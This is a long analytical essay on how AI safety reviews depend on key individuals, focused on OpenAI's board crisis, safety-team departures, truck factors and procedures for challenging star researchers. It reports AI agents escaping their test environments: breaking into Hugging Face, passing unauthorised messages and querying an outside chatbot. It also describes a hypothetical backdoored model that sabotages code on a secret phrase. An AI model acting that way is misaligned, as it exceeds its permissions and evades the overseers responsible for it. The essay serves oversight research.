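Commercial pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI was preparing a new model, Astra, for release, and stopping tests slows a launch. In August the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters about "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But he was describing the company's general situation, and no source connects this urgency with the advice in June or the restart in July. After the attack, OpenAI was willing to accept delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August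 2026) names the incident as one of two developments that had shown the growing risks of its models. The company stopped some training of its newest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

The evidence for poor monitoring and communication is much better. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the systems it uses to watch models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The responders did notice the message board, but what they had learned didn't reach the leaders who needed it. Authority was also unclear, and OpenAI promised in its action plan to clarify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart when models misbehave. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, that policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation.

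The June decision would be a case of key-person dependence if it rested on the only person who understood the test. OpenAI describes the on-call staff only as a group, so the public can't tell whether several people discussed the alarm or one engineer dealt with it.

The company reacted faster to a later escape. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, and the company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

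OpenAI has since built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to shut it down. This removes one kind of key-person dependence, because nobody has to find that researcher to end the experiment. But somebody still has to decide to give the order, which is the step that went wrong in June.

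### How the 2023 board got its information

OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023. But three of its six members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work at the company, so they depended heavily on insiders to know what was happening there. The insiders on the board were Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

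Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in AI, was OpenAI's chief scientist when he wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at D'Angelo's request. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described his part and testified that the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

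Sutskever hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. One was about how Altman had left an earlier job at Y Combinator, an investment firm that funds start-ups. Sutskever got it from Murati, who got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he didn't ask Lightcap about it. He testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him and had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

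The outside directors also spoke to Murati. Toner said in a 2024 interview that both executives had described their experiences with Altman and sent documents. The directors had two senior witnesses, but much of what one supplied came from the other, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The accusations could still be true, since Murati had worked closely with Altman and the directors could read and judge the screenshots for themselves.

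One of the accusations was about the joint OpenAI and Microsoft board that reviewed models for safety before release. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that, according to material in the memo, Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before this board. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that. Only someone who worked at OpenAI could have checked the claim simply by asking him.

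Toner has also said that Altman several times gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they therefore couldn't know how well those processes worked. An outside law firm later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the company's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a problem even if no product is dangerous.

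The directors acted on a memo by Sutskever, but no source reports that they believed it because of his scientific reputation. D'Angelo had asked for the memo, Toner has described concerns of her own, and the directors heard from Murati directly. Sutskever came closer to deference when he trusted Murati without checking what she told him. But she was a colleague with first-hand knowledge of much of it, and he didn't say that her rank had persuaded him.

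There is better evidence of an authority gradient between Altman and the people below him. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but was waiting until a majority of the board wasn't obviously friendly with Altman. He didn't show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever had stopped trusting Altman's judgement, so he kept quiet because of Altman's power rather than out of deference. A star researcher's influence over colleagues doesn't necessarily extend to the chief executive. If a chief scientist with a seat on the board waited that long, a less famous employee might well have waited longer.

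Commercial pressure probably helped reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. A sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was also at risk. Altman was back within five days. Many employees may have signed out of loyalty or because the board had explained so little, and nobody can separate those motives from financial ones.

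The current committee has a clearer mandate than the 2023 board, and Kolter's testimony shows that it asks for evidence before it approves a model's release. But if it has no staff of its own, it still depends on company executives to tell it when something is wrong. In June 2026, the on-call staff knew about the message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not, so even an honest executive might have had nothing to report.

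## What happens to oversight when the key person leaves?

One way to measure how much a safety review depends on a single person is to calculate its truck factor. Programmers use this term for the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or just resign, before a project was in serious trouble. For a safety review, it is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave more than half of the work without a competent owner.

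Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used each file's history to work out who knew the file well enough to maintain it. Then they removed the people who knew the most files, one at a time, until fewer than half of the files had anyone left who knew them. The truck factor, which is the number of people removed, was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57.

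A low number doesn't mean a project will collapse. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing these people would put their project in trouble, those at 24 projects said yes, those at 6 partly agreed and those at 27 said no, usually because someone else could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key author and survived. A developer at one of them credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. But an AI company running a secret experiment can't recruit replacements from volunteers who have already read the code, as an open-source project can.

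### Counting the tasks in a review

Suppose that reviewing the experiment on models that conceal their abilities takes six tasks, four of which only the researcher who designed it can do.

| Task | Who can do it now | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the training method | Researcher | Researcher |
| Say which result should stop the work | Researcher | Researcher |
| Rerun the experiment | Researcher | Researcher, engineer |
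| Interpret the danger tests | Researcher | Researcher, engineer |
| Check the isolated computers | Engineer | Engineer |
| Keep the record of decisions | Two managers | Two managers |

If the researcher leaves now, four of the six tasks will have no owner, so the truck factor is 1. Once she has trained the engineer on two of those four, her departure would leave only two tasks without an owner. The company would then have to lose both people before more than half of the tasks had no owner, so the truck factor would be 2.

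That improvement is smaller than it looks. Training the engineer on just one task would also have raised the factor to 2, because three tasks out of six is exactly half. A review can't continue with only half of its tasks covered, as a software project might. If nobody can say which result should stop the work, covering the other five tasks doesn't make up for it. For the review to continue after the loss of any one person, every task needs at least two people, and three tasks in the last column still have only one.

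The truck factor also depends on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines another difficulty, which is that a programmer may look like an expert in the change history of a file that an AI model wrote and the programmer barely understands.

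The count doesn't measure authority or trust. The engineer may interpret a test correctly and still fail to persuade an executive to halt an experiment that the executive would have halted for the researcher. He may have learned her mistakes along with her method. Training him protects the company if she leaves, but it doesn't provide a second opinion while she is there.

### When star scientists die

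Most departures are hard to learn from because people often leave when something is already going wrong. Sudden deaths largely avoid this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied what happened to co-authors after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly. Using data on 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, it compared the bereaved co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author was still alive. The bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average, and the fall lasted.

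The co-authors seem to have been hurt more by losing the star's ideas than by losing the star's favours. Azoulay and colleagues found a steeper fall among co-authors who worked on subjects close to the star's, and among those whose star was heavily cited. Co-authors of stars with good connections to the main US funder of medical research did no worse than the rest. In a similar later study, Si and Wang (2026) found that high-quality work fell significantly only among partners intellectually close to the person who died.

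The 5 to 8% loss may understate the effect on oversight, because these co-authors were medical school faculty, many with their own laboratories. The comparison left out students and junior researchers, who may be more like colleagues who rely on a star's code. A scientist who loses a collaborator can also switch to a different question, whereas reviewers have to judge the experiment in front of them.

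A star's death can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars lived. After a star died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The papers by these outsiders were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most of the outsiders came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

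Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. They base this partly on the finding that most of the newcomers arrived in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. The stars don't appear to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. This is some of the best evidence that a star's presence discourages challenge, but it doesn't quite show deference, because an outsider might have doubted the star's ideas and still reasonably decided against spending a career competing with such a productive laboratory.

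Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or could limit access to funding and publication. A company that hands a departed star's project to her former team may therefore keep her assumptions after she leaves. It can't count on newcomers to question them either, because outsiders don't have access to the work. The researchers warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, so the results may not hold for a secretive company.

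### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. The company told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research.

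Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that some of the team's remaining members had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. But he estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during the year. John Schulman, the co-founder who led the company's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August.

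The team was already in difficulty before its two stars left, so its closure afterward doesn't mean it couldn't function without them. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute" for months. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A less hostile explanation is that OpenAI preferred to spread safety research across the company. Under either explanation, OpenAI ended the team because of its priorities, and the departures may only have made that decision easier.

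In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who ran its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. The team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, notes that OpenAI made no public announcement, though it told CNBC that he would keep working on safety in his new role. The team's work continued under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing it from day to day.

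The team may still have lost influence. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry had been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If that is right, his successors could take over his tasks without having his influence, a loss that a truck factor doesn't measure. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one anonymous former colleague.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned on 23 October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that no frontier company was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI broke up his team, and other departments absorbed it. The company said it supported his decision to pursue policy research outside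 the industry.

Two of these teams ended when their leaders left, and Preparedness survived. One difference is that OpenAI had publicly promised to carry out the Preparedness team's assessments, whereas the other two teams did open-ended research or gave advice. A team that has to produce something before each launch may be harder to close. Three cases are too few to establish this, and Madry's departure didn't surprise OpenAI, which moved him itself and chose to keep his team going.

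Candela had left the post by April 2025, first to work on healthcare and later to lead recruiting. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation directly addresses key-person dependence, since after a few years several people will have done the job, but it also means that whoever is in charge has seldom done it for long.

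Another former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it, and that safety procedures were "very siloed". In December 2025 OpenAI still had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness and was advertising the job at a base salary of $550,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

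None of this proves that a particular safety review failed because somebody had left. Journalists also tend to notice when the head of a team leaves. They are much less likely to hear about the departure of a little-known but irreplaceable engineer, though losing that engineer could do more harm.

### Handing over properly

OpenAI's next change of safety leader was more orderly. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving as the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. By mid-August the company was calling Jain its head of safety.

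The prompt appointment filled the post, but it doesn't show that the new appointee knew what Heidecke had known. The timing was also unlucky, because Wired broke the news on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. No published account connects the two events.

Anthropic provides a better example of a handover. When Jared Kaplan became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, he took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who had held the post for the previous year and stayed at the company. Kaplan could therefore ask him why Anthropic had interpreted an unclear rule in a certain way. OpenAI couldn't ask Leike or Schulman as easily, since both had gone to Anthropic.

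### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff on existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added that nobody seemed to have lost a job. The company called the change streamlining ahead of a public share sale. On 18 August, however, a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

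The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its story, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now look after separate risks, but disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

For key-person dependence, the number of people who understand each risk matters more. Suppose each of the three leaders were the only real expert in their area. OpenAI would have to lose two of them before more than half the areas had no owner, so the truck factor would be a respectable 2. Yet any one resignation would leave the company unable to judge a whole class of danger. Dividing the work could also make it harder to notice risks that combine, such as a model that makes itself better at hacking. If each leader has capable deputies and the leaders share what they learn, the new arrangement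 could be sturdier than one team under one head. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which description fits.

### A departing author of safety reports

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (quoted from TechCrunch's coverage in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). This suggests that few people there remember why the company made its earlier safety decisions, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving in large numbers. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its employees will have been there for three and a half years.

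Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable. He didn't blame his colleagues, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling them smart and hard-working. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Public accounts don't make clear who took over the reports, but whoever did has a dozen published examples to work from, which is more than most successors get.

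### Should safety staff leave?

On 8 October 2026, five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio published the appeal *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is one of the founders of modern AI research, so his opinion carries unusual weight with the people he was addressing. In a talk in Copenhagen earlier that year, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he had argued that companies race even when people of goodwill lead them, because a company that holds back will disappear. He proposes rules that bind every company.

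*Introducing LawZero* describes another place for researchers to work, a non-profit that Bengio founded to put safety research ahead of commercial aims. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave their current labs, though he presumably founded it because he already thought they should. Critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* reply that the frontier is moving so fast, and costs so much to match, that the safer kind of AI he proposes may arrive too late to matter. If they are right, safety researchers can do more good at the labs that already have the most capable models.

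People who stay are less free to make their case in public, so some of the best testimony for staying comes from people who eventually left. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference. He had friends still doing safety work there. But he wished he had left sooner, and he warned that majority opinion and company incentives shape what seems reasonable to those who remain.

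Staying is more valuable if staff can object safely. On the day of Bengio's appeal, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, published a letter they had sent to its leaders. They argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information. Both claims could be true, because a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know the details.

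Leaving can give someone a bigger audience. Within a week of Robinson's essay, Simon (2026) interviewed him on national radio in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Some of that influence rests on reputation. Matias (2026), a researcher at Cornell University, urged people to act because someone as wise and principled as Robinson had decided that the problem was too deep to solve from inside. Matias knows Robinson and may have good grounds for trusting him, but he is asking everyone else to accept a judgement because of who made it. A former employee's knowledge of what the company is doing also goes out of date quickly.

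The damage to oversight depends on how many people leave. Take the three independent reviewers from the earlier example, who voice every objection and together catch 97.3% of the flaws that the project lead missed. Suppose one leaves and the company hires someone equally skilled who voices only half of their objections. The share of flaws caught falls to about 94%. A second such replacement lowers it to 87%, and a third to 72.5%. Each departure does more damage than the one before, so losing a reviewer might do little harm if the others stay but serious harm if they leave too.

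That calculation assumes the company carries on as before, and Bengio's case is stronger if it wouldn't. The November 2023 staff revolt showed that a threat to leave by nearly everyone at OpenAI could overturn a decision within days. Safety researchers are a small minority, though, and they have mostly left one at a time. OpenAI kept developing frontier models after the 2024 departures.

Bengio's argument is most persuasive for someone whose company hears objections and overrules them, and least persuasive for a researcher who is halfway through a dangerous experiment that nobody else would know when to stop. She could ask the company to halt the experiment before she leaves, or stay long enough to teach a colleague which results should end it.

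## Which review procedures make it easier to challenge a star?

The most promising procedures give reviewers evidence that hasn't passed through the project lead and make them write down an opinion before they hear anyone else's. Researchers have paid more attention to training people to speak up, which has had mixed results. Nearly all the evidence comes from hospitals, aviation, conference reviewing and laboratory games. No published study appears to have tested any of these procedures inside an AI company.

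### Hiding the name

Famous names sway reviewers, but removing them from proposals would achieve little inside a company. Google's engineers could usually guess who had written the code they were reviewing, and a plan to extend a method that one person invented identifies her in its first paragraph. Reviewers who recognise the project also know whose goodwill they may need. Hiding the reviewers' names from the lead has the same weakness if only two people could have written the comments.

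Reviewers, like biosafety committees, have good reason to ask who will run a dangerous experiment, so anonymity works better for a small piece of the evidence. A company could send a statistician one table of results and one question about it, without naming the project. This takes little effort, but the statistician can't tell what the table leaves out.

### Separating the proposer, the reviewers and the decision-maker

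A project lead who picks the reviewers, briefs them and summarizes their views for an executive already has a lot of influence over the decision. In a properly independent review, someone outside the project picks the reviewers, and they report directly to a decision-maker with no stake in the results. No experiment seems to have measured how much this helps. The argument for it comes from cases like Duke's, where the leader under suspicion influenced what the outside reviewers saw.

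One drawback is that the person making the final decision knows less about the work. An executive who can't follow the technical argument may ask the star for a private explanation after the reviewers have reported, and the separation is then only formal. Something similar happened at the Karolinska Institute, where the vice-chancellor cleared Macchiarini on the basis of a reply that the independent investigator hadn't assessed. A company can guard against this by also sending the lead's reply to the reviewers and giving them a day to respond.

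### Evidence that hasn't gone through the lead

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In 19 groups, every member read all the information, and all 19 groups chose correctly. In the other 116, the researchers gave each member only part of the information, so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone but the three together had everything they needed. These groups could talk for as long as they liked, yet only 35% chose correctly.

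One reason is that people tend to discuss what everybody already knows. The groups with divided information brought up 79% of the facts that all three members had read, but just 55% of those that only one member had read. Nicholson describes a meta-analysis of 65 such experiments, which found a strong correlation (0.56) between how much of the scattered information a group pooled and how well it decided. So reviewers who count on the lead to mention an awkward result may never hear about it, even if she is honest.

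The comparison with safety review has limits. The participants knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that together they had enough information to identify that person. Safety reviewers can't be sure that anybody has the evidence they need.

Raw evidence also takes much longer to read than a memo. A reviewer who can't make sense of thousands of test records will ask the lead to explain them, and will then depend on her account again. Reviewers depend on her less if they choose which records to read, including some that she left out of her analysis. Wider access carries a security risk when the records would help someone build a dangerous model.

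### Writing first, then talking

Reviewers who write down their judgements before a meeting can't copy each other, and they have a position to defend if the discussion goes against them. The largest relevant experiment took place at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers submit written reviews before they discuss a paper. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers, chosen at random, and the most critical reviewer for the rest.

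The experiment found no clear sign that the first speaker sways the others. ICML accepted 21% of the papers that a supporter introduced and 25% of those that a critic introduced, a difference small enough to be chance. Average scores hardly changed in either group. Several older experiments had found that the first proposal in a discussion influenced the outcome. Written reviews may explain why the results differ, but every ICML reviewer had written one, so the experiment can't confirm this.

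Juniors are often advised to speak first so that they can't fall in line with a senior colleague. This is easy to do, but judging by the ICML experiment, the order may matter little if everyone has already submitted a written judgement. The first speaker in that experiment was chosen by opinion and not by rank, so it isn't a direct test. In a safety review, speaking first can protect juniors from the senior reviewers' influence but not from the star's, because everyone has read her opinion in the proposal before the meeting starts.

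Agreement among reviewers after a discussion is weaker evidence than it looks. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which pairs of doctors reviewed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two doctors in each pair agree more, but it didn't make different pairs agree more with each other, as it should have if they were all approaching the right answer. The decision-maker should therefore see what reviewers wrote before the meeting as well as what they agreed on afterwards.

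Discussion is still worth having. In an experiment with adolescents, *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, the group's agreed estimate was more accurate than the person's own first guess for 96 of 147 participants. A dominant voice can even improve a group's estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made estimates alone, and some then saw or discussed other people's estimates. Unequal influence tended to help when a few first guesses were extremely high and to hurt when the guesses were evenly spread.

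Estimates of a rare disaster are likely to include a few very high ones. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a model escapes at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 30%. The average is 6.4%, and nearly all of it comes from one reviewer. That reviewer may be careless with numbers or may have noticed something the others missed. No way of combining the five figures can show which, so somebody has to ask the reviewer to explain the estimate.

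### Teaching people to speak up

Airlines train junior crew members to question captains and captains to listen, and the practice has spread to ships, oil platforms, nuclear plants and hospitals. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the evidence that they learned or changed their behavior was mixed, and the review couldn't establish whether the training improved safety. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) still called for better measures of outcomes and stronger research designs in hospitals.

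The best outcome data come from American veterans' hospitals. Their programme taught surgical teams to challenge each other over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, by Neily, Mills and colleagues, compared 74 hospitals that had taken part with 34 that hadn't yet. Over a year, the death rate after surgery fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others.

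The trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, so some of the improvement may have happened without the training. Scheduling and readiness determined which hospitals went first, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. But when the researchers compared similar hospitals, death rates still fell more at the trained ones, and they fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. The training probably did some good, though the checklists may have helped more than the speaking up. It also took a lot of time, because each hospital spent two months preparing and closed its operating rooms for a day.

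Shorter training seems to do less. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* describes a randomised trial in Boston in which 35 experienced anaesthetists attended a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 attended it afterwards. The simulation gave each of them three occasions to challenge someone, and the workshop made no significant difference on any of them. The anaesthetists' most common reasons for holding back included uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience. A reviewer who doesn't understand a star's method has both reasons to hold back, and assertiveness training won't teach her the method.

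Many studies record only attitudes, which can be misleading because few people like to predict that they would stay silent. Schwappach and Gehring (2014) surveyed 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors for *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*. Between 74% and 96%, depending on the circumstances, said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription. In the Boston simulation, only 25% of the anaesthetists challenged a fellow anaesthetist, though the situations differ too much for a strict comparison.

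The 25% figure comes from *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020), which covered 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to speak up. The results were mixed, and few studies used objective measures. In one study, new doctors felt more positive about speaking up to seniors after training, but their behaviour in practical exercises didn't significantly improve. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (August 2026) suggests that healthcare staff may not agree on what "speaking up" means.

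Changing the senior person's behaviour may work better than training everyone else. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes a simulated operation in which encouraged students questioned a surgeon's mistake far more often than discouraged ones. The difference came from a few scripted remarks. The surgeon told one group "Your opinion is important" and the other "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The trial had no group that heard neither kind of remark, so it can't show how much the encouragement helped and how much the discouragement hurt. Asking a star to invite questions takes almost no effort, but she has to react well to the first one.

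### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. Two experiments published in 2001 by the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues cast doubt on this practice. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted, and in some groups one "member" argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this person meant it, while others thought the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

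The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the opinion they already had. In the second experiment, participants suggested solutions to a management problem after a similar discussion. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate had no such effect, even when everybody knew she believed what she was arguing.

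These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right decision. Devil's advocates do better in studies of decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that a devil's advocate improved the decisions of groups whose members had different information, although they recommend the technique only for teams that already handle criticism well. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that also found benefits, but point out that these might come from the more structured discussion.

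An AI model could also play this role, and it has no career to risk. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested this with 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The model's counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the members more satisfied with the process and the outcome. These findings concern attitudes and don't show that the groups made better decisions.

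The evidence for real disagreement is stronger. In the job-candidate experiment, only 7% of groups found the best candidate when all three members initially favoured the same wrong one. When the members disagreed but were all wrong, 26% succeeded, and when one favoured the right candidate, 62% did. Groups that disagreed also talked longer, averaging about 26 minutes compared with 15. A reviewer can therefore improve a decision even with a mistaken objection.

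A company can choose a reviewer who already doubts the method, since it can't order someone to disagree sincerely. The sceptic may be a rival with their own motives, and the star will probably suspect this whether or not it is true.

### A second expert

An objection is easier to press when a result supports it. If a second expert repeats the key analysis from the original records, preferably with their own code, and gets a different result, the discussion can shift from whose judgement is better to why the results differ. The National Cancer Institute's attempts to reproduce Duke's results had this advantage over the earlier arguments about method.

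Having a second expert repeat the star's work is probably the most expensive of the procedures. Repeating a large training run could cost as much as the original, so a company would usually have to settle for a smaller model or a new analysis of the existing results. This procedure can also fail unnoticed, because a second expert who has seen the star's answer may stop checking as soon as their own matches it.

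### Stopping conditions and recorded dissent

A stopping condition is a result that researchers agree in advance will halt an experiment. If that result occurs, a junior engineer doesn't have to argue with a star about stopping, because the star has already accepted the rule. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking test. They might have decided differently under a rule that any unauthorised message between agents halts the test, though somebody would have had to foresee that danger to write the rule.

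Stopping conditions take little effort to write. They fail if the lead makes them so vague that no result meets them, or if she decides whether a result counts. They also fail if results trigger them so often that people learn to ignore them.

With recorded dissent, an objection reaches the decision-maker in the reviewer's own words, and a decision-maker who rejects it must give written reasons. If the reviewer still disagrees, the objection and the reasons both go to someone more senior. Without a record, a summary such as "the reviewers raised some concerns, which the team addressed" can hide almost any objection. One person's objection can also encourage others to speak up. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a majority "liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong.

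People most need a formal route for raising concerns when the problem is someone above them. Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports a study in which junior doctors were much less likely to speak up about a senior doctor's unprofessional behaviour than about a nurse's or a peer's. Some hospitals have created formal routes for nurses who think a doctor's order is dangerous. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* evaluated one with a staff survey, which can't show whether patients were safer. The main drawback of a formal route is that it takes up senior people's time, and it is useless if it sends concerns to the star's closest ally.

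### One review from start to finish

Suppose a celebrated researcher, Ruth, wants to train a large model to sabotage code whenever a secret phrase appears in its instructions, so that she can test whether the company's monitoring tools detect the sabotage. She has already trained a small version, and she reports in a memo that it behaved normally in 2,000 tests without the phrase. Only two colleagues understand her method. Owen works for her, and Ines moved from her team to another group last year.

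Without a special procedure, the three might settle the matter in an afternoon. Ruth would present the plan, Owen would agree, and Ines would have to raise any doubts alone.

With the procedures in place, Ruth submits the plan on Monday to Marta, a vice-president who gains nothing from the results. Marta's office picks the reviewers and excludes Owen because Ruth has a say in his promotion, though he can still answer technical questions. Ines reviews the training method. Karl, a network engineer, reviews the isolated computers, and Sofia, a junior researcher from another field, checks whether the plan's conclusions follow from its evidence.

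The reviewers get the test records from the company's storage system instead of from Ruth. Ines finds 2,600 tests without the phrase, not 2,000, because Ruth's team had excluded 600 in which the test software crashed partway through. In nine of those, the model seems to have sabotaged the code anyway. Ruth acted in good faith. She assumed the crashes had damaged the code, and she may be right.

On Thursday each reviewer sends Marta a written judgement without having seen the others'.

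| Reviewer | What they checked | What they took from Ruth's memo | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | The network and the shutdown controls | That the model is harmless without the phrase | Approve |
| Sofia | The reasoning and the arithmetic | The test results | Approve |
| Ines | The records of all 2,600 tests | The description of the training method | Object |

The plan would pass by two to one in a simple vote. But Marta can see that Karl and Sofia never looked at the crashed tests, so their approval gives her no information about those tests. Ines has also written down that she would change her mind if 600 new tests on repaired software showed no sabotage.

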